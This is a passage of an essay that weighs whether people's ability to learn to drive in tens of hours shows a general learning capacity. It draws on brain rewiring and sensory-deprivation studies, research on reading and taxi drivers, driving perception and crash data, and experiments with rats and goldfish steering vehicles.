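In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet offered a definition that avoids much of this confusion. He separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He defines intelligence as that efficiency over some range of tasks, after allowing for the system's priors, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knows. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this the closest definition to their own, although they object to calling it general. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He introduced the ARC tests, which apply the distinction, in the same paper.

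Suppose two systems pass the same driving test, one after 20 hours of practice and the other after a million hours, or after its engineers wrote in a rule for every junction on the route. They are equally skilled on the day, but the test does not measure how well either would learn to sail. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because engineers can produce it through experience or priors. The teenager's priors have to be counted too, so a fair comparison would give the machine the same priors or use a task for which neither learner has any. Chollet's definition does not specify how large the teenager's priors are, but applying it requires someone to estimate them.

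Another example comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice separately memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, and Beth spends more time planning, but Beth can drive to places she has never been and find a way round rush-hour traffic. She might even be better at laying out the streets of another town.

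The supplement argues that generality is a matter of degree, with some kinds of learning applying to more tasks than others. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered Go, also worked for chess and Atari games, but they couldn't fetch milk from the store. According to the supplement, however, nobody yet has a mature formal theory of what makes one method more general than another.

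Beth's kind of learning may also have an inherited part. Zador describes "place cells" in the brains of rodents and other animals, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot. A young rat forms a map from these cells the first time it explores an open space outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat learns the contents of each one. If people do something similar, Beth's flexibility in a new town comes partly from a mechanism that evolved for navigation, and she may have no comparable advantage over Alice in learning chemistry.

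## Evidence from rewired, deprived and trained brains

If Cannell is right, a patch of cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, should largely adapt to unfamiliar signals, whereas Carruthers's view implies that it should adapt poorly and that a lost patch should be harder to replace. Neuroscientists have tested some of these predictions by redirecting nerve fibres in newborn animals, studying people and animals that grew up without one of the senses, and scanning people before and after long practice.

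### Seeing with the auditory cortex

The rewired ferrets that Cannell cited came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur operated on one-day-old ferrets. They cut the auditory part of the thalamus off from its usual input and destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the places where fibres from the eyes normally end, but left the cortex intact. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex through its usual connections.

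When the ferrets were adults, the team showed them stripes at various angles. Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells with the same preference sit together in patches, and the patches meet at "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle rotates. The rewired auditory cortex had also developed such cells, patches and pinwheels. The researchers recorded from 42 of its cells and from 48 cells in normal visual cortex, and found the two groups about equally selective for angle. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

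But the overall layout was cruder. Maps from four rewired ferrets had about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in three normal animals, and the patches were larger and less regular. The long sideways connections between cells resembled those of visual cortex more than those of normal auditory cortex, but they were less orderly than in visual cortex. The auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of cells, which *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* treats as a possible limit on what input can shape.

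These results don't show how the ferrets experienced a flash of light, since an animal that reacts to light through its auditory cortex might be hearing it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this. They rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, then trained the animal to go left when a light appeared on the normal side and right when it heard a sound. Next, they showed it a light on the rewired side. A ferret that took the light for a sound would have gone right, but the ferrets went left. Strictly, this shows only that they grouped the new signal with lights, though no one could have assumed even that beforehand.

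The ferrets kept responding to such lights after the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual route on that side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to light but still responded to sound. The ferrets could also use the new pathway to tell gratings apart by stripe width, though they could not resolve stripes as fine as a normal ferret can. But the Pallas Lab reports that, in its later work, the rewired cortex handled its remaining auditory signals less well.

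Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the results but dispute the usual interpretation. They say a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby supports new behaviour. Reacting to a light only requires detecting a signal, which auditory cortex already does. The two sensory areas also have similar basic wiring, so the visual signals may have reached circuits that suited them. Nobody knows whether the same would have happened in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

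Their point about detection slightly understates what the animals could do. Telling broad stripes from narrow ones takes more than detection, and hamsters that other researchers rewired in a similar way learned to distinguish stripes by their angle. Their point about wiring is stronger, but it gives little support to massive modularity. If the main sensory areas perform roughly the same operations on whatever reaches them, as Sur's team also suggested, then the senses share a general method, even if it doesn't extend beyond them.

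The ferrets may also have learned less from looking than it appears. The retina and the cortex are active before the eyes open, and *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* describes how this spontaneous activity shapes visual circuits before experience refines them. *Investigating the role of visual experience in the development of different functions* reports that ferrets raised without visual experience still develop largely normal selectivity for angles, though not for directions of movement. Some of the order in the rewired cortex may therefore have come from the spontaneous activity of the eye, which would mean that the cortex was adaptable but an evolved organ supplied part of its training.

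People may be less adaptable than newborn ferrets and hamsters. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* points out that human visual pathways are comparatively mature at birth and that many animals with rewired senses had unusual disruptions early in development.

### Braille, echoes and restored sight

Blind people provide a less artificial test. Many read Braille at about 7.5 characters a second, and some avoid obstacles by listening to echoes. In the 1990s, researchers found that reading Braille activated blind people's primary visual cortex. Disrupting activity there with magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. In 2011, Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who navigate by clicking their tongues. Recordings with echoes produced more activity in the men's visual cortex than recordings without them, but not in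 their auditory cortex.

Cannell considered results of this kind close to decisive. Makin and Krakauer think later research has made them less striking. Magnetic pulses can affect more of the brain than the spot where the researcher applies them. Pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be surprising if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Most of the unusual activity was in higher visual areas, many of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. In blind people, these areas also respond to the same kinds of things as they do in sighted people. For example, an area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to bodies they know by touch or sound.

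Surgeons have restored sight to children as old as 12 by removing dense cataracts present since birth. The children could see something immediately, and they were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines distort the apparent length of bars drawn across them. If touch and hearing had taken over the visual cortex, the children should have needed a long time to reuse it for vision. But some may have had a little vision before the operation, which could have kept the visual circuits intact.

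Cats that are deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting movement. To find out which brain areas were involved, researchers cooled small areas of cortex, which switches them off temporarily. When they cooled an area that normally helps to locate sounds, the deaf cats lost their advantage in locating objects, while hearing cats saw as well as before. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not remove the advantage. In another experiment, deaf and hearing cats alike could not locate visual targets while a visual area was cooled, so the auditory areas could not take over basic vision.

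The first of these comparisons used only three deaf and three hearing cats, but its pattern matches the studies of blind people. Deaf cats locate what they see using a brain area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. The area's function is broader than hearing, so a theory that assigns each area to a single sense is wrong. But locating things is still a specific function, and the area did not take on an unrelated one in the deaf cats, such as telling smells apart.

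### Faces in the same place

Cannell's critic asked why brain regions are laid out in much the same way in different people. The best-studied example is the fusiform face area, a small part of the visual cortex that responds much more strongly to faces than to anything else people see. According to MIT News, Nancy Kanwisher discovered it with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain.

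Cases of adults who become face-blind after damage around this area fit either view. Damage soon after birth is more informative, because a general learner should have time to develop the ability elsewhere in the brain. In 2000 Martha Farah and colleagues described a 16-year-old boy who had brain damage from meningitis he caught when he was one day old. He still could not recognise faces, but he was much better at recognising other objects. One patient can't settle the matter, and he may have had other brain damage that made learning harder.

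Evidence from strokes around the time of birth is similar. Makin and Krakauer note that recovery is often poor and most of these children develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, since some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain go on to speak normally using the matching areas on the right. But in most people those right-side areas are already active during language tasks, so the children are relying more on areas that already helped with language. Cannell replied to such cases that people often recover from serious brain damage by relearning what they lost. They do, but recovery seems to depend on having suitable tissue left.

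The brain's face area seems able to develop without practice at seeing faces. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Fifteen were sighted and 15 had been blind from birth, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. Touching faces produced a selective response in the same part of the brain in both groups. Kanwisher, the senior researcher, told MIT News that visual input probably still matters in sighted people, but that this patch can develop in its usual place without it.

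Two other groups got similar results with sensory substitution devices, which convert images into sound. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi taught adults who had been blind from birth to recognise faces this way, and found that the fusiform area responded more to the trained faces than to other kinds of image (*Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, 2022). Plaza, Renier and colleagues found that the left fusiform face area responded preferentially to simple faces encoded as sound (*Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, 2023).

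An experiment on monkeys seems to contradict all this. Margaret Livingstone's group at Harvard raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore masks, and room dividers hid the other monkeys, though the animals could still hear and smell them. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues reported in 2017 that these monkeys had not developed the patches of face-selective cortex that other macaques have. Areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by the same team, the face areas stayed weaker than in other monkeys even after the animals began to see faces.

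The deprived monkeys also looked at faces no more than at other things. Macaques that grow up normally prefer looking at faces even before they have face patches, which Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017, *Development of the macaque face-patch system*) found emerging between one month and two years of age. Arcaro and colleagues therefore inferred that looking at faces is not innate. This is hard to reconcile with Zador's example of newborn babies who can already tell faces apart, unless the two species differ.

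The human and monkey results may be compatible. Blind people have felt faces, including their own, and have spent their lives talking to people, so they know a lot about faces. But the monkeys could feel their own faces too, and that was evidently not enough for face selectivity to develop. Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections determine where face selectivity arises. An inherited pattern of connections might then make one patch the natural place for faces, but the patch would still need some kind of experience to respond to them, and nobody has shown which kind.

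The monkey researchers doubt that there is any inherited programme for faces. In *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019), Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue that the rules that guide the rest of the cortex are sufficient. An artificial network offers some support for this. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed every picture containing a face from the training images of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Units that responded selectively to faces still appeared, though they were less specific than usual, and the network could still tell faces apart. AlexNet had no built-in face module, so learning about other objects was apparently enough. It is unclear why the same did not happen in the monkeys, which also saw plenty of other objects.

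### Reading and the recycling of old cortex

Recognizing faces is an ancient problem, so an innate mechanism for it would not be surprising. Reading is closer to driving, because it is too recent for natural selection to have produced a brain area specialized for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read. Yet literate people have an area on the underside of the left visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, and it is in nearly the same place whether they read English, Hebrew or Chinese.

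In 2007, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed an explanation they called neuronal recycling. A new cultural skill has to use circuits that evolved for something else. Those circuits must already do something close to what the skill requires, and they must be flexible enough to change. Because they keep many of their old properties, the skill ends up in a predictable place, and some versions of it are easier to learn than others. For reading, the older function is recognising objects from the lines and junctions in their outlines. An area that can detect a T-shaped junction where one branch passes behind another can also learn to detect the letter T.

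The old properties sometimes interfere with reading. A tiger is the same animal whether it faces left or right, so it makes sense for the visual system to treat mirror images as alike. Children learning to read often confuse *b* with *d*, and they have to overcome a habit that is useful elsewhere. Learning to read can also affect the brain's response to faces. In 2010 Dehaene, Cohen and others scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom could not read or had learned only as adults. In the word area, better readers had a stronger response to writing and a slightly weaker response to faces. Even people who had learned as adults showed much of the change.

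Cannell could explain the location without mentioning recycling. The word area receives detailed signals from the centre of the visual field and is well connected to language areas, so a general learner might well put reading there. The language connection probably matters, since Makin and Krakauer report that sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate the same area. The trouble with *b* and *d* is harder to explain if the cortex starts with no assumptions about objects, though a general learner could have picked up the mirror habit from several years of looking at things.

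If recycling applies to driving, a learner adapts older circuits for steering the body, judging gaps and watching other animals move. Driving might take less practice than reading because it is closer to what its circuits already did, so they need to change less. Children usually need years to read fluently, while estimates for learning to drive are in the tens of hours. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most people start to read at about five and start to drive with at least ten more years of experience.

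### Taxi drivers and practised tasks

The best-known studies of drivers' brains are about navigation rather than driving itself. To qualify for a London taxi licence, people spend three or four years memorising some 25,000 streets. In 2000 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared the brains of 16 licensed taxi drivers with those of 50 men who did not drive taxis. In the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, the taxi drivers had more grey matter at the back and less at the front. The back of the right hippocampus tended to be larger in men who had driven taxis for longer.

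People with an unusual hippocampus might have been more likely to become taxi drivers, or years in heavy traffic might have caused the difference. Maguire and two colleagues tested the traffic explanation in 2006 by comparing 18 taxi drivers with 17 London bus drivers, who drive the same streets but on fixed routes, and the difference remained. A 2011 study by Katherine Woollett and Maguire followed 79 trainees and 31 other men for several years. The groups looked alike at the start, but only the 39 trainees who qualified showed growth at the back of the hippocampus. They had also become good at judging which London landmarks were close together, but did poorly at redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

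The last study is good evidence that learning the streets changed the trainees' brains, although those who qualified may have differed from the others in some way the first scans missed. The change took place in a structure that also makes maps in rats. The trainees had to learn the streets, but they did so with a part of the brain that animals used to find their way long before there were people.

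Controlling the car is a different skill, and it becomes effortless with practice. Apprentice wondered as a child how adults could chat while driving. Maximilian Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, uses the same example to introduce his group's research in the university's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026).

His group studied a simpler task, in which participants used an app to sort pictures of cars, blended from different models, into two arbitrary categories. In *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization*, Cox, Scholl and colleagues (2025) measured participants' brain activity after about 4 hours of practice and again after about 16 more, by which time participants had completed over 30,000 trials. The total practice time of about 20 hours happens to match LeCun's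 figure for learning to drive.

After the first 4 hours, sorting the pictures relied on the prefrontal cortex, which is important for deliberate thought and can typically handle only one task at a time. The visual areas distinguished shapes but not the two categories. After 20 hours, they distinguished the categories too. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* reports that they did this in less than 200 milliseconds, apparently before the frontal areas had done much. By then, the visual areas were less closely connected with the prefrontal cortex and more closely with areas that control movement.

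The participants also got better at sorting cars while watching for coloured discs at the edge of the screen. Those whose visual areas had become most detached from the prefrontal cortex tended to improve most. That correlation calls for some caution because the study had only eleven participants, according to Particle.news' *Extensive Practice Rewires Brain to Enable True Multitasking*. Sorting pictures also differs greatly from driving, where the road keeps changing and mistakes matter. Patrick Cox, the study's lead researcher, thinks texting while driving will never be safe however much anyone practises, because it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

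According to Cox, training "put a category-selective area in the temporal lobe that was not there before". This supports the idea that the mind builds new specialised processes when it meets new kinds of task. But the area already responded to shapes before training, and the categories depended on shape, so Dehaene and Cohen could have predicted roughly where the new skill would develop.

### Why plasticity fits both views

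Defenders of either view can accept nearly all of this evidence. Braille readers, taxi drivers and people who sort pictures of cars have all learned things that no gene specifies, as Cannell would expect, but mostly in tissue that already suited the task, as Carruthers would expect. To separate the two views, researchers would have to show whether an area can learn something quite unlike its inherited work, and it is hard to decide what counts as unlike. Before 1988, when Sur's group first reported the rewiring, many people would have said that seeing was quite unlike hearing. To say now that the two were similar all along, because auditory cortex has turned out to handle visual signals, would be circular. Makin and Krakauer avoid some of this circularity by pointing to shared wiring. Sending visual signals to the prefrontal cortex would be a fairer test because its wiring is different.

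Scans also show more about where a change happens than about how. Two areas might learn different things by the same method, or use different methods that look alike in a scanner. Even the location is uncertain for some kinds of learning. James DiCarlo of MIT used to assume that learning to recognise a new object, such as an elephant, mostly changed connections beyond the visual system, because the whole visual system shouldn't become specialised for that one object. A 2026 study in animals, described in MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain*, led him to reconsider how much the visual areas themselves change.

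The inheritance argument depends on how much longer a skill would take to learn without the older circuits, which none of these studies measures. Scans show that good readers use visual cortex with a long evolutionary history, but they can't show whether a brain without that history would need twice as many lessons or a million times as many. No one can test this directly by raising a child whose brain lacks that history.

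## How people, rats and goldfish learn to drive

Researchers can test the inheritance argument less directly by breaking driving into its parts and checking which resemble things animals already did. They can also give an animal with a very different history control of a vehicle.

### Old abilities behind the wheel

In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* (1938), the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks treated driving as a kind of locomotion, much like walking except that the driver uses a tool. They described a "field of safe travel", the shifting region ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. Drivers try to keep this region longer than their stopping distance, and driving starts to feel dangerous when the two are nearly equal. Someone hurrying across a crowded station keeps room to stop in much the same way, but at a lower speed.

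Steering relies partly on optic flow, the way the scene seems to stream past a moving observer. When people walk forwards, the point they are heading for stays still while everything else spreads outwards from it, with nearby things moving fastest. Mishima, in *On the Theory of Affordances and its Application*, argues that people learn to use this pattern by walking and use it again when driving. Driving is harder because the pattern changes much faster at 100 km/h than on foot, and Mishima suggests adding textures to road surfaces to make it easier to see.

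A driver also has to follow a lane. Salvucci and Gray's *A two-point visual control model of steering* (2004) describes how people could do this using two points on the road. The direction of a near point helps them stay in the middle of the lane, and the direction of a far point helps them prepare for the next bend. Neumann and Deml's *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering* (2011), which describes a test of this idea with 42 people in a simulator, puts the near region about 8 metres in front of the car and the far region 0.9 seconds down the road, which is 12.5 metres at 50 km/h and 25 metres at 100 km/h. In another simulator experiment, people who could see only one narrow strip of the road edges, fairly close to the car, steered as well as usual at low speed, but at higher speed they also needed to see a strip further away. A person running along a forest path could use the same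 two points, so the method may be much older than cars.

Practice changes where drivers look. According to *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, a case study of one expert on real roads, experienced drivers can monitor the near road with peripheral vision, so they can look further ahead than novices do. A learner already has both central and peripheral vision, but has to learn which part of the road to watch with each.

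Judging when two things will collide is another old ability. The image of an approaching object grows, and an observer can estimate the time left without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. If an object of width W is at distance Z and approaches at speed v, it covers an angle θ of about W/Z radians. This angle grows at a rate of about Wv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

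$$\frac{\theta}{\dot{\theta}}\approx\frac{W/Z}{Wv/Z^{2}}=\frac{Z}{v}$$

which is the time to collision if the speed stays the same. For example, a car 2 metres wide, 40 metres away and closing at 20 metres a second covers an angle of 0.05 radians, which grows by 0.025 radians a second. The ratio is 2 seconds. The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use this ratio to decide when to brake, and he later suggested that gannets use it to decide when to fold their wings before hitting the sea.

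On a motorway, this ability often helps too late. People generally can't see that an image is growing until it grows by about 0.003 radians a second. The image of the car in the example would reach that rate at about 115 metres, less than six seconds before impact. Brake lights partly make up for this, but a new driver has to learn what they mean and how urgently to respond.

Drivers also have to avoid other vehicles that cross their path. *Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* (Fajen, 2013) discusses a widely used account of how people catch or avoid moving objects, both on crowded pavements and on busy roads. If an observer sees an object in a constant direction as the two get closer, they will collide. The observer should therefore keep that direction constant to catch the object and make it change to avoid a collision. Fajen thinks the account is too simple to explain everything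 people do around moving objects, but it works the same way for a pedestrian and a driver.

Drivers also need a sense of how much space the car takes up. People judge their own width well when walking. In 1987 William Warren and Suzanne Whang found that they start to turn their shoulders when a gap is less than about 1.3 times as wide as they are. A new driver has to learn the greater width of a car, which cannot turn sideways to fit through a gap and whose rear wheels follow a tighter path than the front ones on a bend. People already have to adjust their sense of their bodies as they grow up, which could explain why natural selection produced some flexibility, although growth is much more gradual than the change a new driver faces.

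Predicting what other people will do is also an ancient problem, but a car hides many of the usual clues. A pedestrian's posture and gaze often show whether they are about to step off the kerb. With another driver, the clues may be an indicator, a slight drift or a wheel that has begun to turn. The rules of the road are the newest part of driving. Evolution could not have prepared people to stop at a red light or give way at a roundabout, and they learn such rules mainly through language. A French driver arriving in Britain can learn from one sentence which side to drive on, though the old habit may take longer to lose.

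### From the first lesson to experienced driving

Most people who pass a driving test have practised for longer than the ten and twenty hours that Sutskever and LeCun gave. British learners who pass have had on average about 45 hours of professional lessons and about 20 hours of practice with family or friends, and roughly half of all tests end in failure. Many American states require about 50 hours of supervised driving before a teenager can drive alone, and the Australian state of Victoria requires 120 hours for learners under 21. Legal minimums partly reflect caution, so the British average is a better guide to how long people take to reach test standard.

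Practice beyond that standard still seems to help. In 1993 Sweden lowered the minimum age for learner practice to 16 but kept the licensing age at 18. Those who started early practised for about 118 hours, compared with fewer than 50 before the change, and their crash risk in their first years with a licence was roughly 40% lower. Some of the difference may have come from the kinds of families that chose to start early.

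New drivers are still far from safe when they first drive alone. Researchers fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and found that crashes and near misses were eight times as frequent in the first three months of solo driving as in the last three months with a supervising adult. The teenagers still knew how to steer, so the adults had probably been preventing crashes by noticing hazards for them and keeping them away from difficult roads and bad weather.

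Risk then falls quickly. In Nova Scotia, Daniel Mayhew and two colleagues found that the monthly crash rate of new drivers fell by 41% between the first month and the seventh. The rate usually keeps falling for several years, though for teenagers some of the later improvement comes from growing up.

New drivers mostly need to get better at noticing danger in time. In 2003 A. James McKnight and A. Scott McKnight examined more than 2,000 crashes involving young American drivers and attributed most to poor attention, poor visual search or driving too fast for the conditions, and relatively few to poor vehicle handling. Hazard perception tests measure part of this skill by showing people films of traffic and timing how soon they respond to a developing danger. Drivers with ten or more years of experience tend to respond sooner than drivers in their first few years, and police drivers with advanced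 training respond sooner still.

Teaching can replace some of that experience. In a California trial with more than 5,000 young drivers, researchers gave some a short computer course on where hidden hazards are likely to appear. Over the following year, the young men who took it had about 23% fewer crashes than those who did not, but the course made no clear difference for young women.

Experienced drivers crash so rarely that their safety can only be measured over a very long distance. In the United States in 2024, about one person died for every 83 million miles (134 million kilometres) of driving, and police recorded about one crash of any kind for every half a million miles. Drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. A learner who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours, which is far too short a distance to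 show whether they will crash every 100,000 miles or every 500,000.

The popular claim therefore combines several standards of driving. A teenager may be able to control a car on a quiet road after ten or twenty hours, but typically needs 50 to 70 hours to pass a test and several years to approach the crash rate of an experienced driver. Someone who drives 7,500 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour spends 250 hours a year at the wheel, which adds 750 hours of experience in three years. Proponents of the learner argument can still say that people learn to drive adequately in tens of hours, as long as "adequately" means well enough to pass a test.

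The order in which people learn driving skills fits the inheritance argument quite well. Steering, the part most like ordinary locomotion, improves within hours, while anticipating trouble in traffic takes years. Differences in feedback could also explain this order. Learners see the car drift as soon as they steer badly, but they can usually forget to check a hidden junction without anything going wrong. Even a completely general learner would be slow to correct a mistake that seldom had consequences.

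### Roads built for human drivers

Engineers have fitted many parts of driving to people, including the steering wheel that Apprentice praised. The Ford Model T, which went on sale in 1908, had its brake pedal on the right and a pedal for reverse in the middle, and the driver controlled the throttle by hand. Manufacturers later settled on a common layout, so people now have to learn the controls only once. American traffic lanes are often about 3.6 metres wide, nearly twice the width of a typical car. When American engineers calculate how far ahead a driver needs to see, they usually allow 2.5 seconds for the driver to react, which is longer than most people need. Many authorities also consider the speed that 85% of drivers stay below when they set speed limits, so the limits partly reflect what drivers find comfortable.

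In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, twenty times the 2024 rate. The rate fell because cars and roads became safer, medical care improved, and laws and behaviour changed.

Drivers also adjust how difficult their task is. Gibson and Crooks did not expect better brakes alone to make driving safer, because drivers would learn that they could stop in a shorter distance and would return to the same relative margin of safety. A trial in Munich in the 1980s gave this prediction some support. Drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes took more risks than drivers of similar taxis without them, and had about as many accidents. The long fall in deaths shows that drivers do not cancel out every improvement. But if they cancel out even some, that could explain why, as Apprentice remarks, people can drive "only just barely". If people were better at driving,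 they would probably drive faster, until a couple of drinks again made it dangerous.

The fact that people cope on the roads is therefore weak evidence of human ability. Adults pack a child's school bag so that the child can carry it, so we learn little about what else the child could lift by watching. This weakens the competence argument in particular, since nobody has spent a century adapting the construction of safe AGI to the abilities of engineers. It weakens the learner argument less, because even well-designed controls are useless to someone who can't learn them. Experiments with animals give some idea of how much intelligence such learning requires.

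### Rats in a plastic car

Kelly Lambert, a neuroscientist at the University of Richmond in Virginia, recalls in *Illuminating the Shadows of Neuroscience* (2025) that the rat project began when the cognitive scientist Beth Crawford asked whether Lambert could teach a rat to drive. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the car was a clear plastic food container on wheels, with an aluminium floor and three copper bars. When a rat put its paws on a bar, it completed an electrical circuit that moved the car left, right or straight ahead until the rat let go.

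The rats had a lot of help. Lambert's *I taught rats to drive* describes training that started with simple actions, such as climbing into the car and pressing a lever, and built up to steering towards a destination. The researchers rewarded the rats with Froot Loops, a sweet breakfast cereal, and gradually made them drive further. According to AFP's *Rats trained to drive tiny cars find it relaxing, scientists report* (2019), the team trained 17 rats over several months in a 150 by 60 centimetre arena.

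Crawford, Knouse and colleagues (2020), in *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills*, tested whether a rat's home affected its learning. Five male rats lived in an enriched environment with toys, ladders and wood chips, and six lived in standard laboratory cages. The enriched rats learned to drive more reliably, and they stayed interested in the car after the researchers stopped rewarding them.

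Accounts differ on whether the rats from standard cages learned to drive. The University of Richmond (2019) announced that they "failed their driving test", but *These rats learned to drive tiny cars for science* (2019) reports that both groups learned and that the enriched rats started sooner. Crawford and colleagues claim only that the enriched rats learned more robustly, so the university's wording is probably too strong.

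Playing on a ladder doesn't teach a rat to steer with copper bars, so if the enriched rats really learned better, some benefit of their earlier experience must have transferred to driving. That is roughly what Knoche's comparison between childhood and pretraining would predict. But the groups had only five and six rats, and the enriched rats may have been bolder or more motivated. Standard cages are also unusually dull, so the experiment may have measured the harm done by deprivation rather than the benefit of enrichment.

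Motivation clearly mattered to some of the animals. In a later test, three trained rats could drive to a treat or take a shorter route on foot, and two of them turned away from the treat and ran to the car. Lambert points out that humans did not evolve to drive either, and credits their flexible brains for the ability. This is close to the learner argument, but it also applies to rats. However, rats have pressed bars for food in laboratories for generations. Driving was new because pressing a bar moved the rat and the car together, and the right bar to press depended on where they were heading.

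### Goldfish on dry land

In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms* (2022), Givon, Samina and two colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel gave goldfish a harder-looking problem. They mounted a water tank 35 centimetres square on a motorised platform, with a camera above it to track the fish. When the fish was near a wall of the tank and facing outwards, a computer drove the platform in that direction, and when the fish faced inwards the platform stayed still. If the vehicle came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, the computer stopped it from getting closer.

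Each of the six fish started in the middle of an enclosure about three metres by four and received a food pellet when the vehicle touched a pink board on the wall. Sessions lasted up to 30 minutes and took place every two days. At first the fish seemed to wander at random. With practice, they reached the board more often and by more direct routes, even though the vehicle responded with a delay and the water and tank walls distorted their view of the room.

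The researchers checked whether the fish had merely memorised a series of movements. Two fish started from new places and took routes about as efficient as before. When the team added green, blue and orange boards of the same shape, the fish still headed for the pink one. The team also moved the pink board to the opposite wall. At first, a fish returned repeatedly to the board's old location from different angles before going to the new one, which suggests that it had remembered a place in the room as well as a colour. By the third trial it went straight to the new location.

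Givon and colleagues conclude that goldfish may represent space in a way that works on land as well as in water. Their evidence is limited, since the pink board was visible from everywhere in the enclosure and only two fish took part in the test of starting positions. The controls also suited a fish, because one that tried to swim to the board would end up against the tank wall nearest to it, facing outwards, and the vehicle would then carry it to the board. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning that pink meant food rather than learning how the vehicle worked.

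A later experiment made that explanation less likely. Liu, Givon and colleagues (2025), in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, first trained fish in the usual way. Of the 12 fish in the main group, eight reached the required standard, three died and one failed. The successful fish needed a median of 24 sessions of six attempts, each lasting up to three minutes, so a typical successful fish spent at most about seven hours learning to drive.

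The researchers then changed the controls so that the vehicle moved 45 degrees to the right of the direction the fish faced, which meant that swimming straight at the board no longer worked. Over 15 sessions, the estimated number of successes rose from 1.9 to 3.4 out of six, and the typical error in direction fell from about 11 degrees to almost zero. In another group, which had a 90-degree change, the three remaining fish adapted only partly, improving from almost no successes to about 1.3 out of six.

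A fish could have managed some of this by watching the board slide sideways and correcting its course as it went. To find out whether the fish had learned something more lasting, Liu and colleagues restored the normal controls. The fish then tended to miss in the opposite direction, by an estimated six degrees, as if they still expected the vehicle to veer right. The researchers take this as evidence of an internal model of the vehicle, which would be a very small world model. The six-degree estimate is uncertain, though, and its range includes zero. When the researchers brought back the 45-degree change, the fish started slightly better than they had the first time but did not clearly relearn faster, whereas people and other mammals often do. Goldfish may therefore adapt somewhat differently.

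### What the animals had inherited

Goldfish can steer a simple vehicle to a target, so the task does not require human-level general intelligence. This supports the inheritance argument, because navigating to food is a very old problem and the animals could reuse abilities they already had for solving it. It also fits Brooks's view that a machine could drive without being generally intelligent. Goldfish have no neocortex, the layered structure that makes up most of the human cortex, so basic vehicle control is poor evidence that people have a universal learning machine in theirs.

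Goldfish did not evolve to steer a tank that veers 45 degrees to the right, so their inherited abilities must include learning new relationships between their movements and the results. The last common ancestor of goldfish and humans lived more than 400 million years ago. Its descendants may all have kept this ability, or different groups may have evolved it separately. Either is plausible, because every animal has to cope with growth and injury, and fish also have to cope with currents.

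Such a learner may be general enough to work with fins, legs or wheels and still be no help in learning chemistry. Carruthers could call it a module for controlling movement, because the modules in his theory can learn. If Cannell is right, much the same method should also work for tasks that don't involve movement, but the driving experiments didn't test that.

The rat and goldfish studies also tested only the part of driving that people learn first. The animals moved slowly through small, simple spaces, and the goldfish had a computer to prevent collisions. They did not have to understand road signs or choose a safe speed. Neither goldfish study included a second vehicle, so the fish did not have to predict what another driver would do.

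## Experiments that put people, animals and machines on the same task

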